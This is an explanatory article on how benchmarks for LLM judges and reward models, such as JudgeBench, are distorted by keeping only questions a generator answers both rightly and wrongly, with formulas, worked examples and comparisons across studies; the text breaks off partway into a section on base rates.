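# Selection bias in judge and reward-model benchmarks built only from questions a generator answers both rightly and wrongly

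## How benchmarks for judges are built from pairs of right and wrong answers

Developers use other models to grade the output of large language models. A *judge* is a language model that reads a question with one or more answers and reports which answer is better, or whether an answer is correct. A *reward model* gives each answer a score, and developers treat the higher-scoring answer as the better one. Developers use both in place of human graders, who are too slow and expensive for comparing two versions of a model on ten thousand questions or training one on millions of graded answers.

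Because much depends on these grades, researchers also test the judges. A common method starts from exam questions, maths problems and coding exercises whose answers a program can check. A language model, here called the *generator*, answers each question several times. The program marks every answer right or wrong, and the researchers keep only the questions with at least one answer of each kind. From each of these *mixed-outcome questions*, they take one right and one wrong answer and ask the judge to choose between them.

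The filter makes sense because a question without a wrong answer cannot supply a pair. But it excludes every question the generator always gets right or always gets wrong, and judges in everyday use are given plenty of both. Statisticians call this selection bias, where the cases measured differ systematically from the cases of interest. A judge that picks the right answer in 80% of such pairs may do better or worse on an ordinary run of questions, and the 80% alone is not enough to tell which.

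### What a pair test measures

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or a program has marked one as the better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form, which goes back to work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If a reward model gives two answers to the same question the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is

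exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This exceeds one half exactly when r₁ is the larger score. Training adjusts the model until answers marked as better tend to get higher scores. Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N selection*, they draw N answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to guide further training of the model that wrote the answers.

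The usual test of a judge or reward model is whether it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Pair accuracy* is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which it does, and random guessing gets 50%.

Earlier benchmarks mostly scored judges by how often they agreed with crowd workers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argued that this standard fails on hard material, because crowd workers under time pressure cannot reliably check a proof or a program and fall back on whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. It proposed that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only after that suit the reader's taste in style. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the false reply "Barcelona" should rank above the true reply "1+1=2" because it attempts to answer the question. When both replies attempt the question, the correct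 one should rank higher, even if it is clumsily written. Where a question has a known answer, a program can make that comparison without relying on human opinion.

Checkable questions also let researchers collect mistakes that a model made on its own, by sampling many answers from it and marking them with a program. Some older test sets instead got their wrong answers by deliberately damaging a good answer or by altering the question to force a mistake. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that such mistakes do not resemble the ones a reward model has to score in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

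### From exam question to test pair: JudgeBench

JudgeBench is the simplest example of the method. It contains 350 pairs, and the paper describes its procedure as a way to turn any dataset with an answer key and a checking program into a test for judges.

The source questions came from three datasets chosen for difficulty. The "knowledge" questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each. The reasoning puzzles and competition maths came from LiveBench, whose maintainers release new questions every month so that models cannot have seen them in training. The coding problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of more than 300 problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

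GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, then answered each question k times, and a program compared each final answer with the key. Except on coding problems, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, also checked each answer. Answers on which the two checks disagreed were discarded, so that a correct solution with a formatting error would not be counted as wrong.

A filter then removed every question whose k answers were all right or all wrong. Each remaining question could supply a pair of GPT-4o answers, one that the checks had accepted and one that they had rejected.

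Judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so every judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped. A judge earns credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. If it switches its choice when the order changes, or declares two ties, the pair counts as an error. Reward models skip the swap because they score each answer separately.

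Under that rule, guessing does not always give the familiar baseline of 50%. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. It will score 50% if it picks an answer at random and keeps that choice after the swap, 25% if it picks at random again after the swap, and zero if it always picks the first answer. With a bare prompt, the small open model Mistral-7B came close to the last case, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 trials and scoring 7.4%. PandaLM, a judge trained on crowd workers' preferences, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 trials and scored 13.1%. So a JudgeBench score far below 50% more often means that a judge is inconsistent or indecisive, which the rule penalizes, than that it prefers wrong answers.

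### Why a single generator

Tan and colleagues chose not to pair a right answer from one model with a wrong answer from another, for three reasons. Models differ in ability, so the wrong answers would often come from weaker models and be easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could choose by tone or layout rather than substance. Finally, judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, a bias called self-preference. With answers from several models, some pairs would set a judge's own answer against another model's, making this bias hard to measure or remove.

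When one model writes both answers, a judge cannot use authorship to tell them apart. Length barely helps either, since the correct answers in JudgeBench average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561. The design clearly worked for length, which judges are known to reward, but length is only one part of style.

Keeping only questions that a model answers both rightly and wrongly makes the pairs possible, and it is also meant to make them hard to judge. This second aim rests on the assumption that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

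Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Three of the models did about as well at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did noticeably better as a judge, solving 40.3% of the questions and judging 47.1% of the pairs correctly.

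Solving and judging accuracy match less closely than the totals suggest, though. On the maths questions, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions, while on the coding questions it judged 59.5% correctly and solved 73.8%. Errors in a written-out calculation are apparently easier to notice than bugs in a program that nobody runs. Chance accuracy also differs, since a guess among ten options is right one time in ten and a guess between two answers is right far more often. The comparison supports a correlation between solving and judging that is strong across models and weaker within any one subject.

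In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a similar result by comparing questions. They asked Google's PaLM-2 models to say whether single answers were correct, and measured how far the most common answer to each question outnumbered the runner-up among many samples. The models' verdicts were more accurate on questions where the samples agreed more. They left out their own selection by difficulty for this analysis, so that filtering did not cause the pattern.

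Both findings apply most directly to a model that judges its own work. JudgeBench applies the premise to every judge, using GPT-4o's mix of right and wrong answers to a question as a proxy for difficulty in general. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o. They built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to see how much the choice of generator matters, and Claude's own score fell sharply on that set.

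### How many questions survive

The filter removes most questions. The authors drew 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 at random from each of its 14 disciplines. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of them (just under 25%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 233 (about 17%). For each generator, the authors then picked 11 pairs at random from each discipline, which gave 154 knowledge pairs per generator.

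The published counts do not divide the 1,053 excluded questions into those GPT-4o always got right and those it always got wrong, so it is unclear whether the benchmark mainly lacks easy questions or hard ones. The fixed quota of 11 also gives every discipline the same weight in the final score, regardless of how many questions GPT-4o answered both rightly and wrongly in that discipline.

The value of k was probably 5, judging from the number of responses Tan and colleagues report. They give the rate at which their two checks agreed across 7,000 responses to the MMLU-Pro questions, which is five responses for each of 1,400 questions. (They print the number of questions there as 14,000, which must be a slip, since MMLU-Pro does not contain that many.) With five samples, a question stays in if GPT-4o got it right one to four times.

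Attrition in the other categories is harder to work out. LiveCodeBench had more than 300 problems, with no subsampling before or after, and gave 42 pairs with GPT-4o and 31 with Claude. If each problem gave at most one pair, fewer than one in seven survived. For LiveBench, the authors write that they sampled 100 questions from the maths and reasoning subsets, and that GPT-4o's answers gave 98 reasoning pairs. If the 100 applied to each of several tasks, as seems likely, the survival rate can't be calculated from these figures. Otherwise, GPT-4o would have had to answer nearly every reasoning puzzle both rightly and wrongly.

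The paper's main text lists 56 maths pairs, but its appendix lists 46. Only 56 brings the four categories to the stated total of 350 (154 + 98 + 56 + 42). The reported maths scores also fit 56. GPT-4o's score of 66.07% with a bare prompt is 37 out of 56, and no whole number out of 46 gives that percentage.

With only 350 pairs, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about five points either way at the 95% level, by the usual formula. That is enough to make many neighbouring judges hard to tell apart. The paper reports a check on the set's size, in which six models were rerun after the knowledge category was enlarged from 154 pairs to 770. The order of the six stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to about four points. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 50.7% to 46.5%.

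### Other ways to choose the answers

Frick and colleagues published a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, in the same month as JudgeBench. Half of it records human preferences. The other half, which they call the correctness metrics, uses a stricter version of the mixed-outcome filter.

The questions come from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro again, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit). The four generators were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each generator answered up to 500 randomly chosen questions per benchmark, 32 times per question. The researchers wanted generators of different strength because they expected a stronger model's answers to be harder to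 grade. But each set of 32 answers comes from a single generator, so a judge still compares answers from the same model.

They dropped every question whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, reasoning that a reward model cannot pick a better answer where none exists. Except in benchmarks with very few possible answers, they also dropped questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers right, which leaves questions with between 4 and 28 right answers. The upper limit removes questions that are too easy. The lower limit is meant to exclude lucky guesses, where a model picks the right option after nonsensical reasoning. Without such limits, 32 samples would admit far more lopsided questions than five do, because a question's chance of passing the basic filter rises with the number of samples, k. For a generator with success rate p, that chance is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

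The authors then took up to 128 of the remaining questions per generator in each benchmark, which gave them 2,555 sets of 32 answers. They do not report how many questions the cuts removed, but at least a quarter of the combinations of question and generator must have passed, since there were at most 10,000 before the cuts. Judges cannot easily compare 32 answers at once, so the authors drew five correct-incorrect pairs from each set for them. They also kept the full sets to measure best-of-N selection directly and to relate all these measures to the results of training.

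Whether a question gets both right and wrong answers depends partly on the prompt, so the yield depends on how the generator is run. On MBPP-Plus, for example, some models wrote almost the same program every time, which left few questions with mixed outcomes. The models were therefore told to comment each part of the code, which made their answers longer and more varied.

RewardBench 2 departs further from this pattern by using four answers to each question, one correct and three incorrect. Malik and colleagues credit the reward model only if it gives the correct answer the highest score. Guessing earns 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between chance and a good result. The format is also harder than a pair test for a reward model of the same skill. For example, a reward model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time would win all three comparisons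 in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases if they were independent. They are not, so the true figure could lie anywhere from 40% to 80%.

The benchmark has 1,865 questions in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished requests that real users had typed to a chatbot. Most of the answers come from a pool of 20 models, to limit the effect of self-preference. In a test on 977 prompts with answers from eight models, reward models leaned slightly towards text from the model they were trained from. Tan and colleagues addressed this problem by having one model write all the answers, whereas this benchmark mixes many models so that no single reward model gains much.

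Malik and colleagues built versions of their factuality domain that drew all four answers to a question from one model, and others that drew them from the whole pool. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the versions correlated above 0.85. This is evidence against JudgeBench's assumption that mixing models makes wrong answers easier to spot, which is one of the three reasons for using a single generator, but it covers only factual questions and reward models. In another domain, which tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", they did use one model per question. Otherwise a reward model would have to weigh a good answer that broke the rule against a poor one that kept it, and nobody could say which should win.

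No single generator decides which questions enter RewardBench 2, but a weaker form of the same filter remains because each question needs one right answer and three wrong ones. For the maths domain, RewardBench 2 sampled five answers from each of several strong models, treated the majority answer as correct, assembled one correct and three incorrect answers, and verified every item by hand. In the safety domain, wrong answers were scarce because nearly all recent models handled the harmful requests properly, so RewardBench 2 widened the pool of models and used system prompts (standing instructions to a model) to get some of them to misbehave. When every model answers a question correctly, the makers of such a benchmark can either leave it out or deliberately generate wrong answers.

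CriticBench, Luo and colleagues' test set, came a year before the others and selects more heavily than any of them. PaLM-2 models of five sizes answered grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) 64 times each, and Python exercises (HumanEval) 100 times each, producing 780,000 answers. For each question, Luo and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect answer from each model that had given both, which left 15,000 answers.

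To avoid obvious blunders, which are a poor test of a judge, they did not sample the incorrect answers evenly from all the failures. For the maths and misconception questions, they found the most common wrong answer and sampled from the responses that gave it. For code, they preferred programs that passed most of the tests and failed a few.

A second selection kept only questions where the correct answer appeared about as often as the most common wrong answer. Because HumanEval is small, it removed only the questions there that models got right more often than wrong, and kept the harder ones. The final benchmark has about 3,000 items and leaves out the smaller generators.

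A judge sees one answer at a time and says whether it is correct, so its score is the accuracy of single verdicts rather than pair accuracy. In 2023, every pretrained model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing, and even the largest PaLM-2 reached only 54% on code.

### JudgeBench scores in 2024 and 2026

When JudgeBench appeared, strong models could barely do the task. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a bare prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. The best reward model tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%, although it was far smaller. Only models that reason at length before they reply did much better. The top score in the paper was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting.

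Those scores are now out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), a study of cheap alternatives to language-model judges, tested current models on the same 350 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 with extended thinking reached 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 93.1%.

| Judge | Reported by | How the two orders count | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | Tan and colleagues | inconsistent verdict is an error | 50.9 |
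| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | Tan and colleagues | inconsistent verdict is an error | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes its own answer first | Tan and colleagues | inconsistent verdict is an error | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | Tan and colleagues | does not apply | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Tan and colleagues | inconsistent verdict is an error | 80.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | average of both | 70.1 |
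| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | Subramanian | average of both | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Subramanian | average of both | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking | Subramanian | average of both | 94.7 |

The two groups of scores use different rules, and the newer one is more lenient. It averages accuracy over both orders, so a pair on which the judge changes its verdict earns half credit, while the original rule gives it none. If a judge never declares a tie and its average accuracy over the two orders is a, its score under the original rule is at least 2a − 1, the value it would take if every error came from an inconsistent pair. Opus 5.5 would therefore score at least 89.4% under the original rule, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning at least 86.2%. Both are well above o3-mini, so the progress is real under either rule.

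Reasoning accounts for much of it. GPT-5.6 gains almost nine points when it reasons before giving a verdict. Subramanian also tested Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, though the second figure comes from showing the answers in only one order. A reference answer also helps. Most of the cheap models in the study passed 90% when given one short answer per question from GPT-5.6.

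A judge that scores 94.7% misses the equivalent of about 19 of 350 pairs, and some of those may be mislabeled, so the strongest reasoning models have little room left to improve on this benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page, an undated entry in a database of benchmark results, still describes the set as unsaturated. The page covers 19 judges and provides their responses to individual items, which are more useful for studying selection than any overall score.

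Researchers still use these filtered sets to find the limits of cheaper judges. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. On 1,500 pairs from the original RewardBench, a general collection of preference pairs, JEV came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-6. It trailed by 12 points on JudgeBench and by 14 on a new mix of pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations and JudgeBench's Claude set. JEV therefore looks nearly equal to GPT-6 on RewardBench but too weak to replace it on the other two sets. The collections also differ in subject and in the origin of their labels, so these results do not isolate the filter's effect.

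## How the filter changes the mix of question difficulty

Whether a question passes the mixed-outcome filter depends on how often the generator gets it right. Five attempts will almost always include both a right and a wrong answer if GPT-4o answers the question correctly about half the time, but rarely will if it answers correctly 99 times in 100. The questions that pass are therefore a skewed sample of the original exam.

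### The retention probability

Let p be a question's *success rate*, the probability that the generator answers it correctly on one attempt, and let k be the number of answers that researchers draw. If the attempts are independent, all k answers are right with probability p^k and all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The question drops out in either case, so its *retention probability* is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

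The same formula appears in work on reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a popular training method, a model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer compares with the rest of the group, so it learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. *PATS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, differentiates the formula twice to show that it has a single peak, at p = 0.5. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) adds that the peak is broad. With eight answers per question, the probability of a mixed group is at least one half for every p between about 0.08 and 0.92.

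The table below gives the retention probability for several values of k. The formula is symmetric, so a hard question with p = 0.05 has the same chance of being kept as an easy one with p = 0.95. The last row applies the extra limits in Preference Proxy Evaluations, which required between 4 and 28 right answers out of 32 for most questions.

| Answers per question | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
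|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.02 |
| k = 5 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| k = 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| k = 32, with 4 to 28 right | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |

With five answers per question, a question the generator gets right half the time (p = 0.5) is 19 times as likely to survive as one at p = 0.99. With 32 answers, it is less than four times as likely. Drawing more answers therefore brings the mix of surviving questions closer to the original exam. But Frick and colleagues also applied limits that more than offset this effect. At p = 0.95, their filter keeps 7% of questions with 32 answers, while a filter with five answers and no limits keeps 23%, so the number of answers alone is a poor guide to how strongly a benchmark selects.

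No value of k removes the selection entirely. A question with p of exactly 0 or 1 is excluded for every k, because the generator's answers to it are either all wrong or all right. Questions close to those extremes can be included, but they need many sampled answers. At p = 0.99 it takes 69 answers to reach an even chance of being included, and at p = 0.999 it takes 693. As k grows, the benchmark approaches the set of all questions that the generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

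A small k excludes many questions that are not extreme cases and could have supplied a pair with more sampling. A generator with a success rate of 0.2 on a question gets five wrong answers in a row about a third of the time. *Follow the Mixed Groups* uses a standard Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for unknown success rates. Under that prior, a question with five wrong answers out of five has an expected success rate of about 8%, compared with 1.5% for a question with 32 wrong answers out of 32.

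Applied to the JudgeBench counts, the formula also limits how many questions can have been of medium difficulty for the generator. With five answers, any question with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 has at least a 67% chance of passing the filter. Only 347 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions passed with GPT-4o, so at most about 37% of the 1,400 can have been in that range. On the other 63% or more, GPT-4o was right over 80% of the time or under 20% of the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 233 questions passed, so at least 75% were outside the range. Most of the questions were therefore either easy or hard for each model, and the filter removes such questions most often.

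### One pair per question or every pair

The retention probability gives the right weights when each surviving question contributes the same number of pairs, as in Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses five per question. Using every correct-incorrect pair instead weights the questions differently.

Among k answers there are k(k − 1) ways to choose a first answer and then a different second one. The first is right and the second wrong with probability p(1 − p). The expected number of correct-incorrect pairs is therefore

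k(k − 1)p(1 − p).

With k = 5, a question at p = 0.5 yields 5 pairs on average, and one at p = 0.95 yields 0.95. Using every pair therefore increases the skew towards questions of medium difficulty. The first question counts about 5.3 times as much as the second, compared with 4.1 times if each surviving question contributed one pair.

It also makes the skew independent of k. The factor k(k − 1) is the same for every question, so their relative weights are always p(1 − p), however many answers the researchers draw. More answers then reduce the random error in the score but leave the population as it was. That population is the one that a benchmark with k = 2 describes, because two answers can form at most one pair and the retention probability is 2p(1 − p). (Studies that compare siblings weight families in much the same way.)

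### A worked example

In an invented example, 60% of an exam's questions are easy for the generator (p = 0.95), 15% are middling (p = 0.5) and 25% are hard (p = 0.05). Researchers draw five answers to each question and take one pair, a right answer and a wrong one, from every question that has both. Of 1,000 questions, about 136 easy ones, 141 middling ones and 57 hard ones remain, a third of the total. Middling questions rise from 15% of the exam to 42% of the benchmark, while easy ones fall from 60% to 41% and hard ones from 25% to 17%.

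Now suppose that a judge picks the right answer in 85% of the easy pairs, 65% of the medium ones and 55% of the hard ones. The filter lowers its pair accuracy on the benchmark to 71.5%, from the 74.5% it would have had if the researchers had kept sampling until every question supplied a pair.

Other designs applied to the same exam and the same judge give other scores.

| Design | Easy (%) | Middling (%) | Hard (%) | Pair accuracy |
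|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question, one pair each | 60 | 15 | 25 | 0.745 |
| k = 32, one pair each | 58 | 18 | 24 | 0.742 |
| k = 5, one pair each | 41 | 42 | 17 | 0.715 |
| k = 2, or every pair at any k | 37 | 48 | 15 | 0.708 |
| k = 32 with 4 to 28 right, one pair each | 21 | 71 | 9 | 0.683 |

The gap between the benchmark score and the score over all questions has a simple general form. If R is a question's retention probability and A is the judge's accuracy on pairs from that question, the gap is

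Cov(R, A) / E[R],

where the covariance and the mean run over all questions in the exam. The score is too low if the judge does worse on the questions that tend to survive, and too high if it does better on them. If its accuracy is the same at every success rate, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. Dividing by E[R], the share of questions that survive, means that the same covariance matters more in a benchmark that discards more.

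Four imaginary judges show the possibilities, with the same exam and k = 5.

| Judge | Easy | Middling | Hard | All questions | Benchmark | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.745 | 0.715 | −0.030 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.678 | 0.717 | +0.039 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.730 | 0.736 | +0.006 |

Judges A and B look equal on the benchmark, although A is almost seven points better over the whole exam. Judge D beats A by two points on the benchmark but trails it by one and a half points over the whole exam. The bias depends on the judge, so it does not cancel out when judges are ranked on the same filtered set.

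The direction of the bias also depends on the mix of questions before filtering. On a harder set, with 5% easy, 15% middling and 80% hard questions, judge A's accuracy is 0.58 over all questions but 0.60 on the benchmark. The filter now raises the judge's score instead of lowering it as before, because it mostly removes questions on which the judge does badly. It is unclear whether JudgeBench's filter removed mainly easy or hard questions, so the direction of its bias is uncertain.

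### Does accuracy vary with the success rate?

Real judges do not seem to behave like Judge C, whose behaviour would eliminate the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025). They had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, 64 times each, and then had the same models judge a sample of the answers one at a time. They measured a question's difficulty as the average success rate across all 15 models.

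Judges accepted correct answers more often on easier questions, in all three subjects and across model families. How often they rejected wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty. The proposed explanation is that a judge tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so on a hard question it may reject a correct answer because its own answer is wrong. An automated check found this kind of solving error in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems.

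These verdicts on single answers also have an implication for pairs. Suppose a judge gives independent verdicts on the two answers in a pair, and a coin flip decides whenever the verdicts are the same. Its pair accuracy is then the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the first share rises as questions get easier and the second stays flat, pair accuracy rises too, as it does for judge A. Filtering a mostly easy exam would then understate the judge's accuracy, and filtering a mostly hard one would overstate it.

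The filter uses one generator's success rate, which can differ from an average over 15 models. In a smaller analysis of maths problems, Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty separately for each generator. The two judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, again accepted more correct answers as the problems got easier.

Differences between judges also vary with difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, better solvers were barely better judges, and in maths their judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%. A benchmark that draws heavily on medium-difficulty questions may therefore show larger gaps between judges than one made of hard questions, although this inference also relies on difficulty averaged over many models.

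### Changing the generator

A question's success rate depends on the generator, the prompt and the sampling settings. If GPT-4o gets a question right half the time and Claude gets it right 99% of the time, then with five answers from each, the question has a 94% chance of entering a benchmark built with GPT-4o and a 5% chance of entering one built with Claude.

Tan and colleagues' second JudgeBench set, built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, has 270 pairs, compared with 350 in the first.

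| Judge | Score on GPT-4o's pairs (%) | Score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 | −19.5 |

Claude leads GPT-4o by almost eight points on GPT-4o's pairs but trails it by nine on Claude's own pairs. Anyone choosing between the two models as a judge would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks, even though both use the same source datasets and procedure.

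Knowledge questions make up 44% of the first set and 57% of the second, but this explains very little of Claude's drop. If its score in each subject had stayed the same, the change in subject mix would have lowered its total by only half a point. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 1.2 points, nearly half of its small decline.

GPT-4o did not score higher on Claude's pairs than on its own, possibly because Claude's pairs are harder for both judges and each judge also scores lower on pairs it wrote itself. If so, the four scores imply that Claude's pairs are about 11 points harder and that the penalty for judging one's own pairs is about 8 points. Switching to the other model's pairs removed the penalty for both judges, but the pairs became harder for GPT-4o and easier for Claude, so the two effects nearly cancelled for GPT-4o and added up for Claude. This assumes that the penalty is the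 same for both judges, and four scores are too few to test that. The estimated penalty has a margin of error of five or six points either way, so the penalty is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The swap also doesn't show what causes the penalty, because changing the generator changed the questions as well as the answers. Claude may have done badly because its set contains the questions that are hard for it, or because it tends to mistake its own wrong answers for right ones, even on questions it could otherwise handle. Having Claude answer the questions selected with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o answer those selected with Claude, would help to separate these explanations.

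### Is the bias confined to the generator?

Tan and colleagues acknowledge the penalty but argue that "this bias is confined to the model used for response generation" and that all other judges are compared fairly. They report that the gaps between the other models they compared were similar on both sets. The evidence suggests that the penalty is largest for the generator, but it probably affects other models too, because models share training data, methods and sometimes an entire base model.

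In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Their filter removed only the questions that were easy for the chosen model, whereas the mixed-outcome filter removes questions at both ends of the difficulty range. They then tested separately trained models. Those with the same pretrained base as the filtering model typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose, so the penalty to the filtering model extended to closely related models.

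The ranking of the unrelated models also changed with the choice of filtering model, especially when that model was strong. Part of this was probably noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with a particularly strong model. When scores bunch together near chance, small differences change the ranking. Mixed-outcome benchmarks with low scores and few pairs can have the same problem.

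*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine benchmarks. Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers more often accepted wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less often accepted wrong answers from other families. Filtering a solver's answers with a judge also helped less when the two models' answers were more similar. This suggests that the bias extends beyond the generator to other models and weakens gradually as they become less similar to it.

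However, some of the apparent family effect in this comparison may come from the strength of the solver. When a strong model judges itself, it is judging a strong solver, whose mistakes are hard for any judge to spot, while its results on other families also average over weak solvers.

Models from different families also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on a second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. That leaderboard had 12,032 questions, most with ten options, which matches MMLU-Pro, the source of JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

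On both leaderboards, models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on the other. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. So on a JudgeBench pair, a strong judge from another company may well reach the same wrong answer as GPT-4o and therefore be inclined to prefer it.

Shared errors distort a benchmark's ranking when some judges share more of the generator's errors than others do. A question that misleads every model equally lowers all scores without changing the ranking. The overlap with the generator could differ between judges, since judges' errors are only partly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that level, the ten provide only as much information as about 3.5 independent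 judges, but each still has many errors of its own.

These studies support a weaker claim than the JudgeBench paper makes. The penalty is probably largest for the generator, smaller for models built on the same base or by the same developer, and smaller still for strong models from other developers. None of the studies measured these differences on JudgeBench.

### What happens as generators improve

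A better generator leaves fewer questions to build pairs from. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the generator, the number of surviving knowledge questions fell by a third. The number of pairs fell from 98 to 51 in reasoning and from 56 to 34 in maths, with a smaller drop in coding. JudgeBench describes Claude as the stronger reasoner, which fits the formula, since retention falls as success rates climb towards 1.

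A stronger generator also changes which questions survive. In the invented exam, a new generator might raise the success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 on the easy questions, from 0.5 to 0.9 on the middling ones and from 0.05 to 0.5 on the hard ones. About a third of the questions still survive, so the benchmark is almost the same size as before. But hard questions now make up 72% of it, up from 17%. If judge A's accuracy on each group stays the same, its score falls from 0.71 to 0.60 only because the mix has changed. If the success rate rises further, to 0.9 on the hard questions and 0.99 on the middling ones, only 14% of the questions survive.

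In practice, the judge's accuracy on each question would probably fall too, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, which largely removes the effect of question selection. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may have contributed to the gap, but nearly all the judges in the study showed the same pattern.

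JudgeBench's main set therefore consists of questions that GPT-4o answered both rightly and wrongly in 2024. A current model such as Claude Opus 5.5, which judges nearly 95% of the pairs correctly, can presumably solve most of these questions easily. Rebuilding the set with a current generator would restore the difficulty, but it would also select different questions, so scores on the old and new versions would not be comparable.

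## What is lost when every test item holds a known share of right answers

The filter changes which questions a benchmark contains, and pairing then changes the proportion of right answers. A question the generator gets right 19 times in 20 supplies one right answer and one wrong one, and so does a question it gets right once in 20. Half of the answers in the benchmark are therefore right. In RewardBench 2, where each item has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, a quarter are right.

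Outside a benchmark, the share of right answers, called the *base rate*, depends on the generator and the questions. It is high when a strong model answers routine questions and low when a weak model attempts hard problems. A pair test also guarantees that one of the answers is right, but a judge has no such guarantee when it checks a single answer, or ten answers to a problem that the generator cannot solve.

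### How the base rate changes the meaning of a verdict

For a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, the *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

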